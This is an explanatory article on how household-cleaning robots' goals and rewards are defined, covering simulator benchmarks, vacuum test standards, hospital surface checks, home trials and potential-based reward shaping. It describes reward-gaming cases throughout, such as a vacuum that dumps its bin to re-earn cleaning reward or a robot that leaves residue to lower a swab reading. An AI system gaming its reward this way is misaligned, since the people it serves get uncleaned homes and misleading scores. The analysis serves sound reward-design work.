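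- a stain covers a table in the dining room
- a bar of soap and a dishtowel are inside a cabinet in the kitchen
- there is a sink in the kitchen
- the robot is standing on the dining room floor

The goal is a single statement, which in slightly simplified notation is

(not (covered table stain))

A person would expect more from the job than the goal requires. The goal has no conditions for the soap, the towel or the sink, so the robot can leave the wet towel on a chair and the cabinet door open. The simulator tracks each substance separately, so a table covered in soapy water passes as long as fewer than 50 particles of stain remain. The robot can also damage other things in the room and still meet the goal.

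Such a short goal has the advantage of leaving the method open. The robot can wipe in any pattern, fetch the towel or the soap first, and use either hand. A reward like robosuite's, which gives points for reaching and contact, prescribes much more of the method.

### Scoring part of a household job

*BEHAVIOR* (2021) introduced a benchmark of the same name that measures progress with a number called Q. For each acceptable way of reaching the goal, the benchmark calculates the fraction of goal statements that are true at the same time. Q is the largest of these fractions, and an activity is complete when Q reaches 1.

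Q is useful when a goal has many statements. A robot that has put away six of ten objects scores 0.6. The table task has only one statement, so its Q is either 0 or 1, and a robot that removes 900 of 1,000 stain particles scores 0, the same as a robot that removes none. As a reward for this task, Q would be extremely sparse because it would stay at 0 until the robot finished.

The 2021 paper used Q as a reward. The researchers trained policies on the 12 simplest activities, with realistic movements and cameras, and no policy made any goal statement true. They also built five small practice tasks with one goal statement each. The policies learned all five when the objects and their starting positions stayed the same. The score for removing a stain dropped to 0.28 when the starting positions varied, and to 0.11 when the objects varied too. The score for soaking an object stayed above 0.9.

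The definitions may explain part of that gap. In iGibson 2.0, an object counts as soaked by default after touching one droplet of water, whereas a stain counts as removed only after half of its particles are gone. A robot could soak an object by accident but would be unlikely to remove a stain that way. The researchers didn't test this explanation, and the tasks differ in other ways.

Robots have since become far better at these activities, mostly by learning from demonstrations. The project's yearly contest had 50 tasks in 2025, and the best team reached a Q of 0.26 on the hidden test scenes and fully completed 12.4% of attempts, according to BEHAVIOR's *Challenge Leaderboard*. The 2026 contest had 100 tasks and cut the time limit from twice the average human time to 1.5 times. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that its second-placed system reached a Q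 of 0.615 on the hidden scenes and fully completed 41.2% of attempts. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports 0.641 and 45.4% on the public scenes, with at least one full success on 88 of the 100 tasks.

The two years aren't directly comparable because half of the 2026 tasks were new. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) compares results on the 50 tasks common to both years. Its learned policy was developed from the system that won in 2025, and Q on those tasks rose from 0.260 to 0.371.

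All these figures are averages over a mixture of household jobs. BEHAVIOR (2026) lists wiping and spraying among the skills the contest exercises, along with cooking, slicing and pouring, so a rising average doesn't show that robots have become better at cleaning. Larchenko et al. and He et al. trained their policies to copy the 20,000 human demonstrations supplied with the contest. Both teams used the predicates as a test, which is some evidence that the definitions work for judging robots, but not that they work as rewards.

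Larchenko and colleagues found that people demonstrating a task often carried on for a while after the goal statements had become true. The contest's evaluation stops as soon as they are true, but the 2025 policy had also learned from the extra frames, and it often stopped before reaching the goal. For 2026 the team cut each demonstration at the moment of success, and failures in which the robot did things in the wrong order fell by about half on the ten tasks they reviewed. They made other changes at the same time, so the cut may not account for all of the improvement.

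During a test, the robot has no access to the predicates and must judge from its cameras and joint sensors whether it has finished. For 14 of the tasks, the team gave control to GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model, which did much better than their learned policy (a Q of 0.639 against 0.108). GPT-6 Astra sometimes got stuck in a loop when a task looked complete but wasn't, as could happen if 60 faint stain particles remained on a table.

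### Area visited as a stand-in for clean floors

Fine dust on a floor is hard to detect with a camera a few centimetres above it, so designers of floor-cleaning robots often reward coverage, the area the robot has passed over. The software divides the floor plan into small squares and gives the robot one point for each square that its brush reaches for the first time. A 20-square-metre room has 2,000 squares of 10 by 10 centimetres, so a complete run earns 2,000 points.

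If a robot were rewarded for every visit to a patch of floor, it could drive in a circle all afternoon and keep collecting reward. Rewarding only the first visit prevents this, but it leaves no reason to go over a stubborn patch twice and ignores how much dirt each patch holds. Suppose 80% of the dirt in a 20-square-metre room is sand on the one square metre inside the front door. A robot that cleans everywhere else has covered 95% of the floor but removed only 20% of the dirt. If it also crosses the sand once and picks up half, it gets the full reward and leaves 40% of the dirt behind.

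Measuring coverage accurately also requires the robot to know where it is. If its wheels slip on a rug, the map can mark floor as cleaned that the brush never touched. The map also marks floor as cleaned when the dust bin is full or the brush has jammed. Some designers might score the fraction of reachable floor covered instead of the number of squares, which makes scores comparable across rooms of different sizes. But if the software updates what counts as reachable, a robot could then raise its score by pushing a door shut.

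Coverage, the floor area a robot has visited, can be measured with only a map and an estimate of the robot's position, which a mobile robot needs anyway. It lets designers reward progress throughout the run and end the task when the robot has visited the whole floor. Area visited is close to dirt removed where the dirt lies fairly evenly and one pass removes most of it. It is a poor proxy at entrances, under the dining table and around the cat's litter tray, where a household most wants the cleaning done.

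### Tidy rooms

Tidying is easier to define than cleaning in one respect, because each object is either where it belongs or not. *SERF* (2026), which tests a way for robots to build and use a map of their surroundings, includes a BEHAVIOR task in which the robot must put two dice, two teddy bears, two board games and a toy train in the same bookcase. The robot gets up to 38,372 steps, twice the average length of the demonstrations, or about 21 minutes at the simulator's usual 30 steps per second.

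All seven toys must go in the same bookcase, so if there are two bookcases, the goal has two acceptable solutions, and Q is the higher of their two scores. If the robot puts four toys in one bookcase and three in the other, four of the seven are in place under the first solution and three under the second, so Q is 4/7, or 0.57. Moving a toy from the smaller group to the larger raises the score.

An object counts as inside a container, such as the bookcase, if straight lines through its centre of mass, along two perpendicular directions, hit the container on both sides. By this measure, a teddy bear lying face down under the board games is as tidy as one sitting on a shelf. *BEHAVIOR* also proposed separate measures of how much the robot displaces and changes other things, how long it takes and how far it travels. None of these enters Q, so a robot that clears the toys but knocks over a lamp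 still scores 1.

Designers can add statements about the lamp, but a room contains hundreds of things that the person asking for tidying would never think to mention.

### Whether cleaning ever ends

All the definitions so far have a finishing point. Lew and colleagues end an episode when no dirty pixel is visible, and BEHAVIOR ends one when every goal statement is true. iGibson 2.0 explicitly assumes that no new dust or stains appear after the simulation starts, but in a home, dust keeps settling after the robot has cleaned.

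Designers can treat each cleaning session as an episode and let a person or a timer decide when the next one starts. The reward function then doesn't have to specify how clean a home should be on an ordinary day. Alternatively, they can define a task without an end, in which the robot is penalized at each moment for the dirt present and for the effort it spends removing it.

A small calculation shows what this involves. Suppose dust settles on a table at g units a day, the robot loses one point per unit of dust per day, and each full wipe costs c points for energy, noise and wear. If it wipes every T days, the dust averages gT/2, and the daily cost is

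gT/2 + c/T

which is lowest when T = √(2c/g). With g = 2 and c = 9, the robot should wipe every three days, at a cost of 6 points a day, while wiping daily would cost 10. So the state of the table depends heavily on c, a number that describes the wiping and has nothing to do with dirt. A designer who sets it for the sake of the battery has also decided how dusty the furniture gets.

Rewards that suit a single cleaning session can go wrong over longer periods. Lew and colleagues' spill reward is based on the change in dirt. Over a year, without discounting, those changes add up to the dirt at the start minus the dirt at the end, so a robot that wipes daily and one that wipes monthly receive almost the same total reward. A discount factor γ restores only a weak preference for the cleaner table. The discounted total equals a constant minus (1 − γ) times the discounted sum of the dirt levels,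 so with γ = 0.99 dirt weighs a hundredth as much against the penalty for moving as it would if the reward penalized the dirt level directly.

Rewarding a robot only for the dirt it removes, without counting new dirt that arrives, is worse. In the long run the robot removes as much dirt as falls, however rarely it cleans, so it gets little reward for keeping the table clean between cleanings. It can also get more reward by making more dirt, for instance by emptying its own dust bin onto the floor and cleaning it up again.

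### The definitions side by side

None of these definitions includes a physical test of the surface, such as weighing the remaining dust. A table or room that most people would call dirty or untidy can meet any of them.

| Definition of clean or tidy | Sensor or state it needs | What it counts as clean by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Crumbs gathered near the table's centre (Lew and colleagues) | Position of every crumb, from the simulator | A neat pile of crumbs, which still has to go in a bin |
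| No dirty pixels in the image (Lew and colleagues) | Camera and colour filter | Dirt the colour of the table; dirt on the floor, without the separate penalty |
| All markers wiped (robosuite) | Contact between wiper and markers, from the simulator | A surface that a real, dirty cloth would have smeared |
| At least half of the particles gone (iGibson) | Particle counts at the start and now | A very dirty table that is still half as dirty |
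| Fewer than 50 particles left (BEHAVIOR) | Particle count for each object and substance | A table with 49 particles of stain, or one covered in soapy water |
| Whole floor visited | Map and the robot's estimated position | Sand that one pass didn't pick up; floor the robot wrongly believes it crossed |
| Every object in its place (*SERF*) | Position of every object, from the simulator | Toys in a heap on the right shelf, beside a broken lamp |

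## How dirt is measured in test standards, products and home trials

A laboratory can put a known weight of dirt on a clean floor before the robot starts, then work out what share the robot removed. None of the definitions in the previous section measures that share.

### Weighing the dust

The international standard for testing robot vacuums, IEC/ASTM's *Surface cleaning appliances* (2020), is built around this idea. Technicians spread test dust over a marked area of hard floor or carpet, and the robot drives across it in a straight line. Afterwards they take out the dust container and the removable filters and weigh them together. In its simplest form, the score is

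pick-up = 100 × (weight after − weight before) / weight of dust laid

so a robot whose container and filters gain 16.4 grams from 20 grams of dust scores 82%.

The test conditions are strict because the weights are small. During the cleaning tests, the room must be within 2 degrees of 23 °C, with a relative humidity between 45 and 55%. The carpets and dust must spend at least 16 hours in such air beforehand. The laboratory tests at least three robots of the same model, using scales that must be accurate to 0.02 grams, which is a tenth of a percentage point in the example above.

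The standard has further tests for medium-sized and large debris, and for fibres on carpet. In the fibre test, a person rates the carpet by eye from 1 to 5, using example photographs for comparison.

Technicians test coverage separately, in a room with furniture, curtains, a mirror and a hanging lamp. A tracking system records the robot's position and heading, and the technicians use these to calculate which parts of the floor its suction opening has passed over. This is more reliable than the robot's own map, which wheel slip can distort. If dust is spread evenly, a robot that picks up 82% of the dust in its path in one pass and crosses 90% of the floor once removes about 74% of the dust in the room.

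The standard lists topics that have been discussed but not yet included, such as pick-up in corners and along edges, and dust that the robot blows back into the room. The 2022 IEC/ASTM amendment still leaves these out. It also restricts the cleaning scores to comparisons between robots, so they are not meant for ranking a robot against an ordinary vacuum cleaner.

The standard describes how to measure but sets no pass mark. The European Commission also says its ecodesign rules do not cover robot vacuums. Those rules require ordinary mains-powered vacuum cleaners to pick up at least 75% of the dust on a test carpet.

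Even when dust is weighed, a score of 100% doesn't necessarily mean the floor is clean. In 2016, more than half of the ordinary vacuum cleaners sold in the EU scored above 111% on hard floors. Such scores are possible because the hard-floor test uses a floor with a crevice in it. A robot whose reward used the same formula and treated 100% as a clean floor would stop too early.

### Dust collected and dust left behind

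Weighing the dust in the container doesn't show where the rest went. Allergy Standards' *Robotic Vacuum Cleaners* describes a certification test in which testers spread dust containing allergens, run the robot, and measure how much dust and allergen remains on the floor. They do the test three times each on linoleum and carpet. To pass, the robot must cut the allergen by 90% on hard floor and 80% on carpet.

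The two methods can give different scores for the same run. Suppose that, of the 3.6 grams in the example that never reached the container, 1 gram is stuck around the brush, 0.6 grams is in the air and 2 grams is still on the floor. The robot scores 82% for dust collected and 90% for dust removed from the floor. The floor score matters more to someone walking barefoot. People with asthma would care about the 0.6 grams in the air, so Allergy Standards measures airborne particles separately.

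Hair shows more clearly that dirt removed from the floor may not reach the dust box. The robot vacuum maker Dreame lays out 0.2 grams of pet hair and 0.6 grams of human hair in strands up to 30 centimetres long, then weighs the hair from the dust box, the roller brush and the side brush separately. If 0.5 grams ends up in the box and 0.25 grams is tangled in the brushes, the floor is nearly free of hair, but a third of what the robot picked up never reached the box. A robot rewarded only for a hair-free floor would get a high reward for this until the brush jammed.

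Measuring by weight also favours heavy dirt. A teaspoon of sand weighs several times as much as all the hair in Dreame's test, so a reward per gram would encourage a robot to look for grit and ignore the fluff that a visitor would notice. Consumer testers avoid this problem by matching the measure to the dirt. According to *Robot vacuum cleaners*, Consumer NZ weighs the sand that a robot collects from floors and carpets, but judges corners and embedded cat hair by looking at what is left.

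All of these tests depend on someone laying the dirt beforehand. In a home, 5 grams in the container might be nearly everything that was on the floor or a tenth of it. The same difficulty arose in *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026), which tested a robot that cleaned a pedestrian underpass. The study checked the robot's work by inspecting the floor and taking photographs, and measured its speed in square metres per minute. A reward for speed alone would favour a robot that skims over the floor, so it has to depend on the inspection too.

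### How hospitals check a surface

A hospital surface can look spotless and still carry bacteria, so hospitals use several checks that detect different things.

Visual inspection is the quickest way to measure dirt. An inspector can check a whole room in minutes and will notice blood, dust and stains, but not bacteria or a thin film of residue.

A swab test can detect some of what the inspector misses. It measures ATP, a molecule that living cells use to carry energy. A staff member rubs the swab over a small patch and mixes it with an enzyme that gives off light when it reacts with ATP, and a handheld meter reports the brightness within about a minute. Food, blood and skin flakes also contain ATP, and a single bacterium contains very little, so a smear of soup can give a worse reading than a dangerous number of bacteria. Some disinfectants interfere with the reaction. Meters from different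 makers use different scales, so their readings aren't interchangeable.

Bacterial culture comes closest to measuring the risk of infection. Staff press a plate of nutrient gel against the surface, keep it warm for a day or two and count the colonies that grow. The count includes only living organisms that can grow on that gel, so it misses viruses.

Hospitals can also dab a fluorescent gel on a surface before cleaning, then shine an ultraviolet lamp on it to see whether the gel has gone. This tests whether somebody wiped that spot, much like the markers in robosuite's Wipe task, but gives little information about how clean the rest of the surface is.

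These checks can easily disagree. A freshly disinfected worktop with an old ink stain fails by eye but passes the ATP and culture tests. A tray wiped with a damp cloth after lunch may look clean and grow few colonies, but fail the ATP test because a film of food remains. A bed rail with a few resistant bacteria on it may pass by eye and by ATP but fail on culture. How often this happens depends partly on the pass marks. A hospital that adopts a stricter ATP limit will find more surfaces that look clean but fail the ATP test, even though the surfaces haven't changed.

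A robot would also learn something different from each check. Culture takes two days to give a result, which is too slow for a reward. A robot that practises 100 wipes a day would make 200 before the first result arrived. Culture would be more useful after training, to test whether a robot trained on a faster reward leaves surfaces safe.

ATP readings are fast enough to use as a reward, but they measure only the patch under the swab. If the tester always swabs the same place, the robot can learn to clean only that place, so the tester would have to choose the patch at random. A robot that controlled its own disinfectant might also learn to leave enough residue to dim the light the test measures, which would lower the reading.

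### What floor robots can sense

A robot vacuum at home has no clean reference floor or laboratory scales, so it has to rely on sensors that pick up signs of dirt. A reward based on each sensor would encourage something slightly different.

| Sensor | What it measures | What a reward based on it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Particle sensor in the suction path | Particles that strike it on their way to the dust container | Sucking up grit, wherever it came from; little or nothing for very fine dust |
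| Camera that looks for stains | Patches that look different from the surrounding floor | Removing visible marks, or spreading them until they no longer stand out |
| Sensor in the water that washes the mop | How cloudy the water is | Bringing dirt back on the mop, or keeping the mop clean, depending on the sign |
| Map of area covered | Floor that the robot believes it has crossed | Crossing every part of the floor once |

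The particle sensor detects dirt entering the robot, but the designer cares about how much is left on the floor. A reward of one point per particle strike would still have an advantage over a coverage reward, because it would draw the robot to the sand by the front door. But like any reward for removing dirt, it would also reward the robot for making a mess and cleaning it up.

A designer can estimate the remaining dirt by comparing passes over the same patch. Suppose the sensor registers 300 strikes on the first pass and 210 on the second. If each pass removes the same share of the loose dirt, that share is 1 − 210/300, or 30%. The patch therefore started with 300 / 0.3 = 1,000 particles, of which 490 remain. A reward could then depend on the fall in this estimate instead of the number of strikes.

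The estimate covers only dirt that the suction can loosen. If people have trodden another 500 grains deep into the carpet, the sensor still registers 300 and 210 strikes, so the estimate is 490 although the patch holds 990. A blocked brush is worse, because the sensor then registers no strikes, as it would on a clean floor.

Some docking stations wash the mop and use a light sensor to measure how cloudy the water becomes. If it is very cloudy, the robot goes back and mops again. This rule is sensible for a robot with a fixed cleaning pattern, but a learning robot rewarded for clear water would do best by holding the mop off the floor, and one rewarded for cloudy water would keep returning to dirty spots such as the doormat. The reading also combines everything the mop has touched since its last wash, so it can't show which part of the floor was dirty.

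The same sensor can therefore be good enough to trigger a second pass and still make a poor reward. A learning algorithm tries many behaviours and keeps those that score well, so it may find ways to change the reading without removing dirt, which a fixed rule would not do.

### Who decides "done" in home trials

Humanoid robots do chores for which a dirt sensor is no help. In September 2026 the Californian company Figure published results from 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area that its robot had never entered before. The robot tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds, so none of the chores involved removing dirt. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026) sets out the scoring rules, which Figure fixed before the trials:

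- Living room: the robot puts 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, taking no more than a minute per toy.
- Towels: the four corners of each folded towel meet to within an inch, and each towel takes no more than three minutes.
- Bed: the pillows and both corners of the duvet reach the top third of the bed, with the fabric smooth, in no more than a minute for each pillow and each side of the duvet.

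A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole chore, and as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. Most of these conditions can be checked with a count, a ruler or a stopwatch, but "smooth" needs a person's judgement.

The robot succeeded in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a version that was not pretrained on Index, Figure's collection of videos of people doing everyday tasks. Леви's column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, reports 237 successes in 420 trials for the pretrained robot and a success rate of 8.3% for the other version.

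Counting only whole chores makes the scores lower and the gap between them wider. If a robot had to pick up 14 toys, with the same independent chance of success on each, a 56% chance of finishing would correspond to about 96% per toy, and 9% to about 84%. The real trials weren't this simple, since the 56% covers all three chores and a robot can try again after dropping a toy. But a sixfold difference in finished chores can come from a much smaller difference in each step. The finished chore is the right measure for someone who wants a tidy room, though it would be a very sparse training reward.

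Figure calls the result "zero-shot" because the homes and objects were new to the robot. It had already practised the chores on data from other places, as 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* explains. Both versions used the same task data and faced the same starting conditions, so the comparison is good evidence that the pretraining helped. The 56% is less certain as a forecast for other homes. If the 420 trials were independent, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points either way, but each home had 14 trials on average, and one cramped bedroom can spoil several of them.

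Scorers applied the rules in these trials, but in daily use the robot has to decide for itself when to stop. Figure's *Helix*, the company's page on an earlier model, describes one way to do this. The model predicts when to stop by outputting, along with its movements, an estimate of how much of the task is complete. If the estimate reaches 100% while a toy is still behind the sofa, the robot stops with the chore unfinished.

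Tau Robotics, which began sending humanoids to clean homes in San Francisco in July 2026, leaves more of the decision to people. In KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city*, Tau's chief executive, Alex Koch, says that a human operator and AI jointly control each robot. The operator works from a central location, according to Humanoid Guide's *Tau Robotics offers humanoid cleaning service in San Francisco*. PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco* reports that the robots vacuum, wipe counters, empty the rubbish and clear light clutter for $30 an hour, and that the company requires an adult to stay at home throughout the visit.

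So the operator, who sees the counter through the robot's cameras, and the customer, who can touch it, probably decide whether it is clean. The one-hour limit on sessions also matters. If Tau trained a reward on the operators' decisions, the reward would also miss any dirt they overlook on camera.

1X, another humanoid maker, plans a similar arrangement for its home robot NEO. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, NEO will arrive with basic autonomy, and owners can schedule an expert to supervise it remotely during harder tasks. A chore that NEO finishes with the expert's supervision shows what the two can do together.

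### What company reports leave open

Companies choose which homes, chores and time limits to test, and those choices affect the result as much as the robot does. The research group Epoch AI found that most robot demonstrations use a system tuned to a particular task and setting, and it advises against assuming that the skill transfers unless a test shows it. Figure's trials are better than most because Figure tested its robots in new homes and kept the same version of the model throughout, but the trials cover only three chores, with objects that Figure picked. Videos are weaker evidence. According to Humanoid Guide, ABC News found that one of Tau's videos ran faster than real time, and a robot's speed matters when a visit lasts an hour.

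Outside researchers can run their own tests of a company's product. *Enabling Tidying Tasks in Robotic Vacuum Cleaners* (2026) tested the Roborock Saros Z70, a robot vacuum with an arm, alongside the researchers' own design, a vacuum that pushes objects between folding plates. They ran 20 trials with each of seven household objects. A trial with their own robot succeeded if the object ended up entirely inside a marked zone without tipping over or escaping on the way, while the Roborock had to pick the object up and put it down in the zone. Outside tests can be biased too, and this one suited a robot that pushes, because the objects lay on an open hard floor, away from walls, with their destination half a metre straight ahead.

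Households also need a much higher success rate than the one that makes a good research result. According to Market Business News, Figure cautions that general humanoid robotics isn't solved, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* argues that a home robot would have to succeed almost every time. At 56% per chore, a robot that did three independent chores a day would complete all three on roughly one day in six, and someone would have to check its work every day to know which days those were.

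## What can be proved about shaping terms

The robot vacuum that empties its bin onto the floor to earn more reward for cleaning is an old textbook example. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook, Russell and Norvig (1995) warn that a clever machine scored on the dirt it cleans up would bring in a load of dirt each morning. In a later edition, according to a reader's notes titled *Russell Norvig Chapter 02*, the machine repeatedly cleans up and dumps the same dirt.

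Suppose the floor has five pieces of dirt, and a robot earns one point for each piece it collects. A robot that collects them all and stops earns 5. If it instead empties its bin onto the floor and collects the dirt again, it earns 10, though the floor ends up no cleaner. Discounting doesn't remove the incentive. If each piece takes one step to collect and emptying the bin takes another, then with γ = 0.99 cleaning once earns about 4.9, cleaning twice earns about 9.5, and repeating the cycle forever earns about 84.

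Russell and Norvig's remedy is to measure how clean the floor is, though they admit this is harder than weighing the dirt. Designers can still give a point for each piece of dirt collected if the robot also loses a point for each piece it puts back. A theorem from 1999 generalizes this idea.

### The theorem and its proof

The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), the potential, which is usually higher for states that look closer to the goal. Each time the robot moves from a state s to a next state s′, the reward function adds

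F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the base reward, meaning the reward the designer had before shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding F leaves the best policies unchanged. The best policies with F are exactly the best policies without it, however badly the designer chose the scores.

The proof needs only addition. Take an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T. After discounting, the first three shaping terms contribute

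- γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The γΦ(s₁) in the first line cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels the −γ²Φ(s₂) in the third, and so on to the end of the episode. Only two terms survive:

total shaping = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The robot's actions can't affect Φ(s₀), because the episode starts in s₀. The other term vanishes if the task never ends, since γᵀ shrinks towards 0, or if the designer sets the potential to 0 wherever an episode can end. Shaping then changes every policy's return by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the best policy is still the best and the gaps between policies don't change.

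### The vacuum with a potential

For the vacuum, let Φ be minus the number of pieces on the floor. Without discounting, each piece the robot collects raises Φ by 1 and earns 1 point. If the robot then empties its bin of five pieces onto the floor, Φ falls from 0 to −5 and the robot loses the 5 points it earned by cleaning. With γ = 0.99 the individual rewards change slightly, but the discounted total is still the same.

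| What the robot does | Pieces left on the floor | F for the step | Discounted total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collects the first piece | 4 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Collects the second | 3 | 1.03 | 2.06 |
| Collects the third | 2 | 1.02 | 3.06 |
| Collects the fourth | 1 | 1.01 | 4.04 |
| Collects the fifth | 0 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Empties the bin onto the floor | 5 | −4.95 | 0.29 |
| Collects all five again | 0 | 1.04 down to 1.00 | 5.00 |

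*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects a common misstatement about loops. Individual steps in a loop can earn positive shaping rewards, but no policy can raise its return by going round the loop.

Because the shaping term F adds 5 whether the robot cleans once or twice, only the base reward can make one behaviour better than the other. If the base reward is a bonus for a clean floor at the end of a fixed session, both behaviours earn the same total. If the robot also loses a little reward for every movement, cleaning once earns more.

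### Why other shaping terms have no such guarantee

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. To guarantee that a shaping term calculated from each move preserves the best policies, without knowing how actions change the state or what the base reward is, the designer must use the potential-based form, apart from harmless changes such as multiplying the whole reward by a positive number. A different term may do no harm in a particular task, but the designer would have to show that for that task.

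The original vacuum reward is a simple example of a different kind of term, which rewards increases in Φ but does not penalise decreases. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, analysed a bonus of this kind for a simulated agent that crosses a small grid to reach a goal. The agent can move back and forth between two neighbouring squares in six actions, including turns. Repeating this loop yields a discounted return of about 2.0, which is of the same order as the return for reaching the goal. In 20 training runs with this bonus, no agent learned the task.

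Rewarding progress towards a goal without penalizing movement away from it is a mistake that goes back at least to 1998, when Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle to ride to a goal. The bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Klassen's slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), reduce the problem to a chain of states in which each move earns −1 and reaching the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal, a move forward and a move back together earn 2 − 1 = 1, so repeating them for long enough earns more than 100. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each move away, the pair earns −2, as it did before shaping.

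One-time bonuses avoid such loops but can still change the best policy. Suppose a vacuum has enough battery for one room, and the base reward is 5 for the living room and 4 for the kitchen. A one-time bonus of 3 for entering the kitchen makes the kitchen the better choice, 7 to 5. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes the same distinction for reward functions that a language model generated. It adds that bonuses repeated at every step are a more direct problem because they can favour delaying completion, as when a wiping arm lingers beside the last patch.

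Researchers have tried to bring arbitrary shaping terms under the theorem. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), a 2015 method converted any reward of the usual kind into a potential-based one, but a 2022 paper showed that the conversion could change the best policy. The 2022 paper proposed the simpler safeguard of shrinking the shaping terms to zero during training. *AtomicRL* phased out its dense reward in much the same way.

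### What happens when the episode ends

When the shaping terms are summed over an episode, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) does not cancel, and it depends on where the robot finishes. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows how this term can change which goal a learner chooses. In its example, goal A has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while goal B has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The start has a potential of 0, so without discounting the shaped return is 0 + 1,000 = 1,000 for A and 100 + 10 = 110 for B. The learner therefore learns to choose A, although B has the higher true reward. Setting the potential of both goals to 0 restores the true returns.

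Grześ concludes that the potential must be 0 in the terminal state. Ng and colleagues required only that shaping stop once the robot had reached the goal. Grześ's own PhD thesis had set F to 0 on the step into the goal, which still leaves a term in the return that depends on the last state before the goal.

Because the end state has a potential of 0, a robot vacuum that does nothing earns the same discounted total from shaping as one that cleans the whole floor. If the session times out with the potential still at −5, the last step to the end state earns the robot +5, which brings its discounted total for the session to 5. The theorem requires these totals to be equal. If shaping favoured the robot that cleaned, the designer would no longer have a guarantee that the base reward alone determines the best policy.

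The OmniGibson simulator has a similar reward function, PotentialReward, which rewards the robot for lowering a potential such as the distance to its goal, so the sign is reversed. According to BEHAVIOR's documentation, this is the only reward function for the household activities. If it had the exact form, with the potential set to 0 at the end, every policy would earn the same return and the robot would have nothing to learn. As the documentation describes it, the function rewards the plain fall in the potential, so it is a base reward, like Lew and colleagues' spill reward.

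Setting the potential to zero at the end of an episode also discards information that designers would like the robot to have. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that if the base reward is given only at the goal, all episodes that end without reaching it get the same return, however close they came. In the hope of faster learning, the paper allows nonzero potentials at the end and gives up the guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

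*Beyond Pixels* (2026) describes a version of this problem in which a robot arm lifts an object and drops it at the last step. The arm gets almost the same return as one that never grasped the object, because both finish in states with a low potential. The paper adds a record of milestones the arm has reached, such as a certain level of progress, and adds a separate term to the potential for each one. A drop then lowers the part of the potential that depends on the object's position but doesn't erase the record. The paper proves that the best policy for the shaped task, with the record as part of the state, is also a best policy for the original task.

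The cancelling sum also limits what the milestones can do. If the drop ends the episode and the potential there is 0, the two failed attempts again earn the same total. The milestones can make the totals differ only if the potential at the end is above 0, and the arm then earns reward for partial progress in addition to the base reward.

Time limits are a milder complication. Khabibullaev and Dandekar keep the potential of the state at the time limit, so its discounted value remains in the total shaping reward. With 324 steps and γ = 0.99, this remainder is at most about 4% of the largest potential, but with 100 steps it could be up to 37%. It does no harm if the algorithm treats the time limit as an interruption and still counts its estimate of future reward.

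### A guarantee about the best policy, not about learning

The theorem is about the returns of finished policies over whole episodes, but a learning algorithm works from individual rewards. Early in training, when the robot still performs poorly, the choice of potential makes a large difference to learning.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured the effect of shaping terms in 160 training runs on grid tasks, changing only the reward. In one task, the agent has to cross a line of lava through a single gap, and stepping into the lava ends the episode with a reward of 0. The agent sees only nearby squares. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, which ignores the lava, and another used the shortest route through the gap. The agent learned faster with the shortest-route potential than with the sparse reward alone, but the straight-line potential made no detectable difference.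 The best policies were almost exactly the same in all three cases, apart from the small remainder at the time limit.

The straight-line potential also led to more than twice as many deaths in the lava early in training, probably because the potential is set to zero when the episode ends. Halfway to the goal, a step into the lava raises the potential from about −0.5 to 0 and earns about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. The shaping rewards add up to the same total over a whole episode either way, so the lava never becomes the best choice, but an agent still acting almost at random gets a large reward when it dies. Similarly, a vacuum that fell down the stairs with five pieces of dirt still on the floor would receive 5 points for the fall, nearly five times what it gets for collecting a piece.

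Standing still can also earn a reward. With five pieces on the floor, a vacuum that doesn't move gets 0.99 × (−5) + 5 = 0.05 at every step, and with one piece left it gets 0.01. If it stood still forever in front of five pieces, its discounted total would be 0.05 / (1 − 0.99) = 5, the same as for cleaning them up. When some of their runs got stuck in loops and never learned, Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected this small reward. Their grid had a wall in place of the lava, and their agent saw only a 5 × 5 patch. They added a constant to the potential so that standing still earned a small penalty, but some runs still got stuck, so the cause of the loops is still unclear. These are small grid worlds, but the same arithmetic applies to a robot arm.

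The theorem can help in choosing a good potential. Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions stays the same. If Φ(s) equals the best return the robot could still get from s, the best achievable value after shaping is 0 in every state, which is easy to learn. Klassen's slides give an example from the 1999 paper, a grid in which each step has a reward of −1 and a move succeeds 80% of the time. The number of steps still to go is roughly the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, so minus that number is a sensible potential. By the same reasoning, if a vacuum takes about 12 steps to find and collect each piece, and each step has a reward of −1, then −12 per remaining piece is a better potential than −1.

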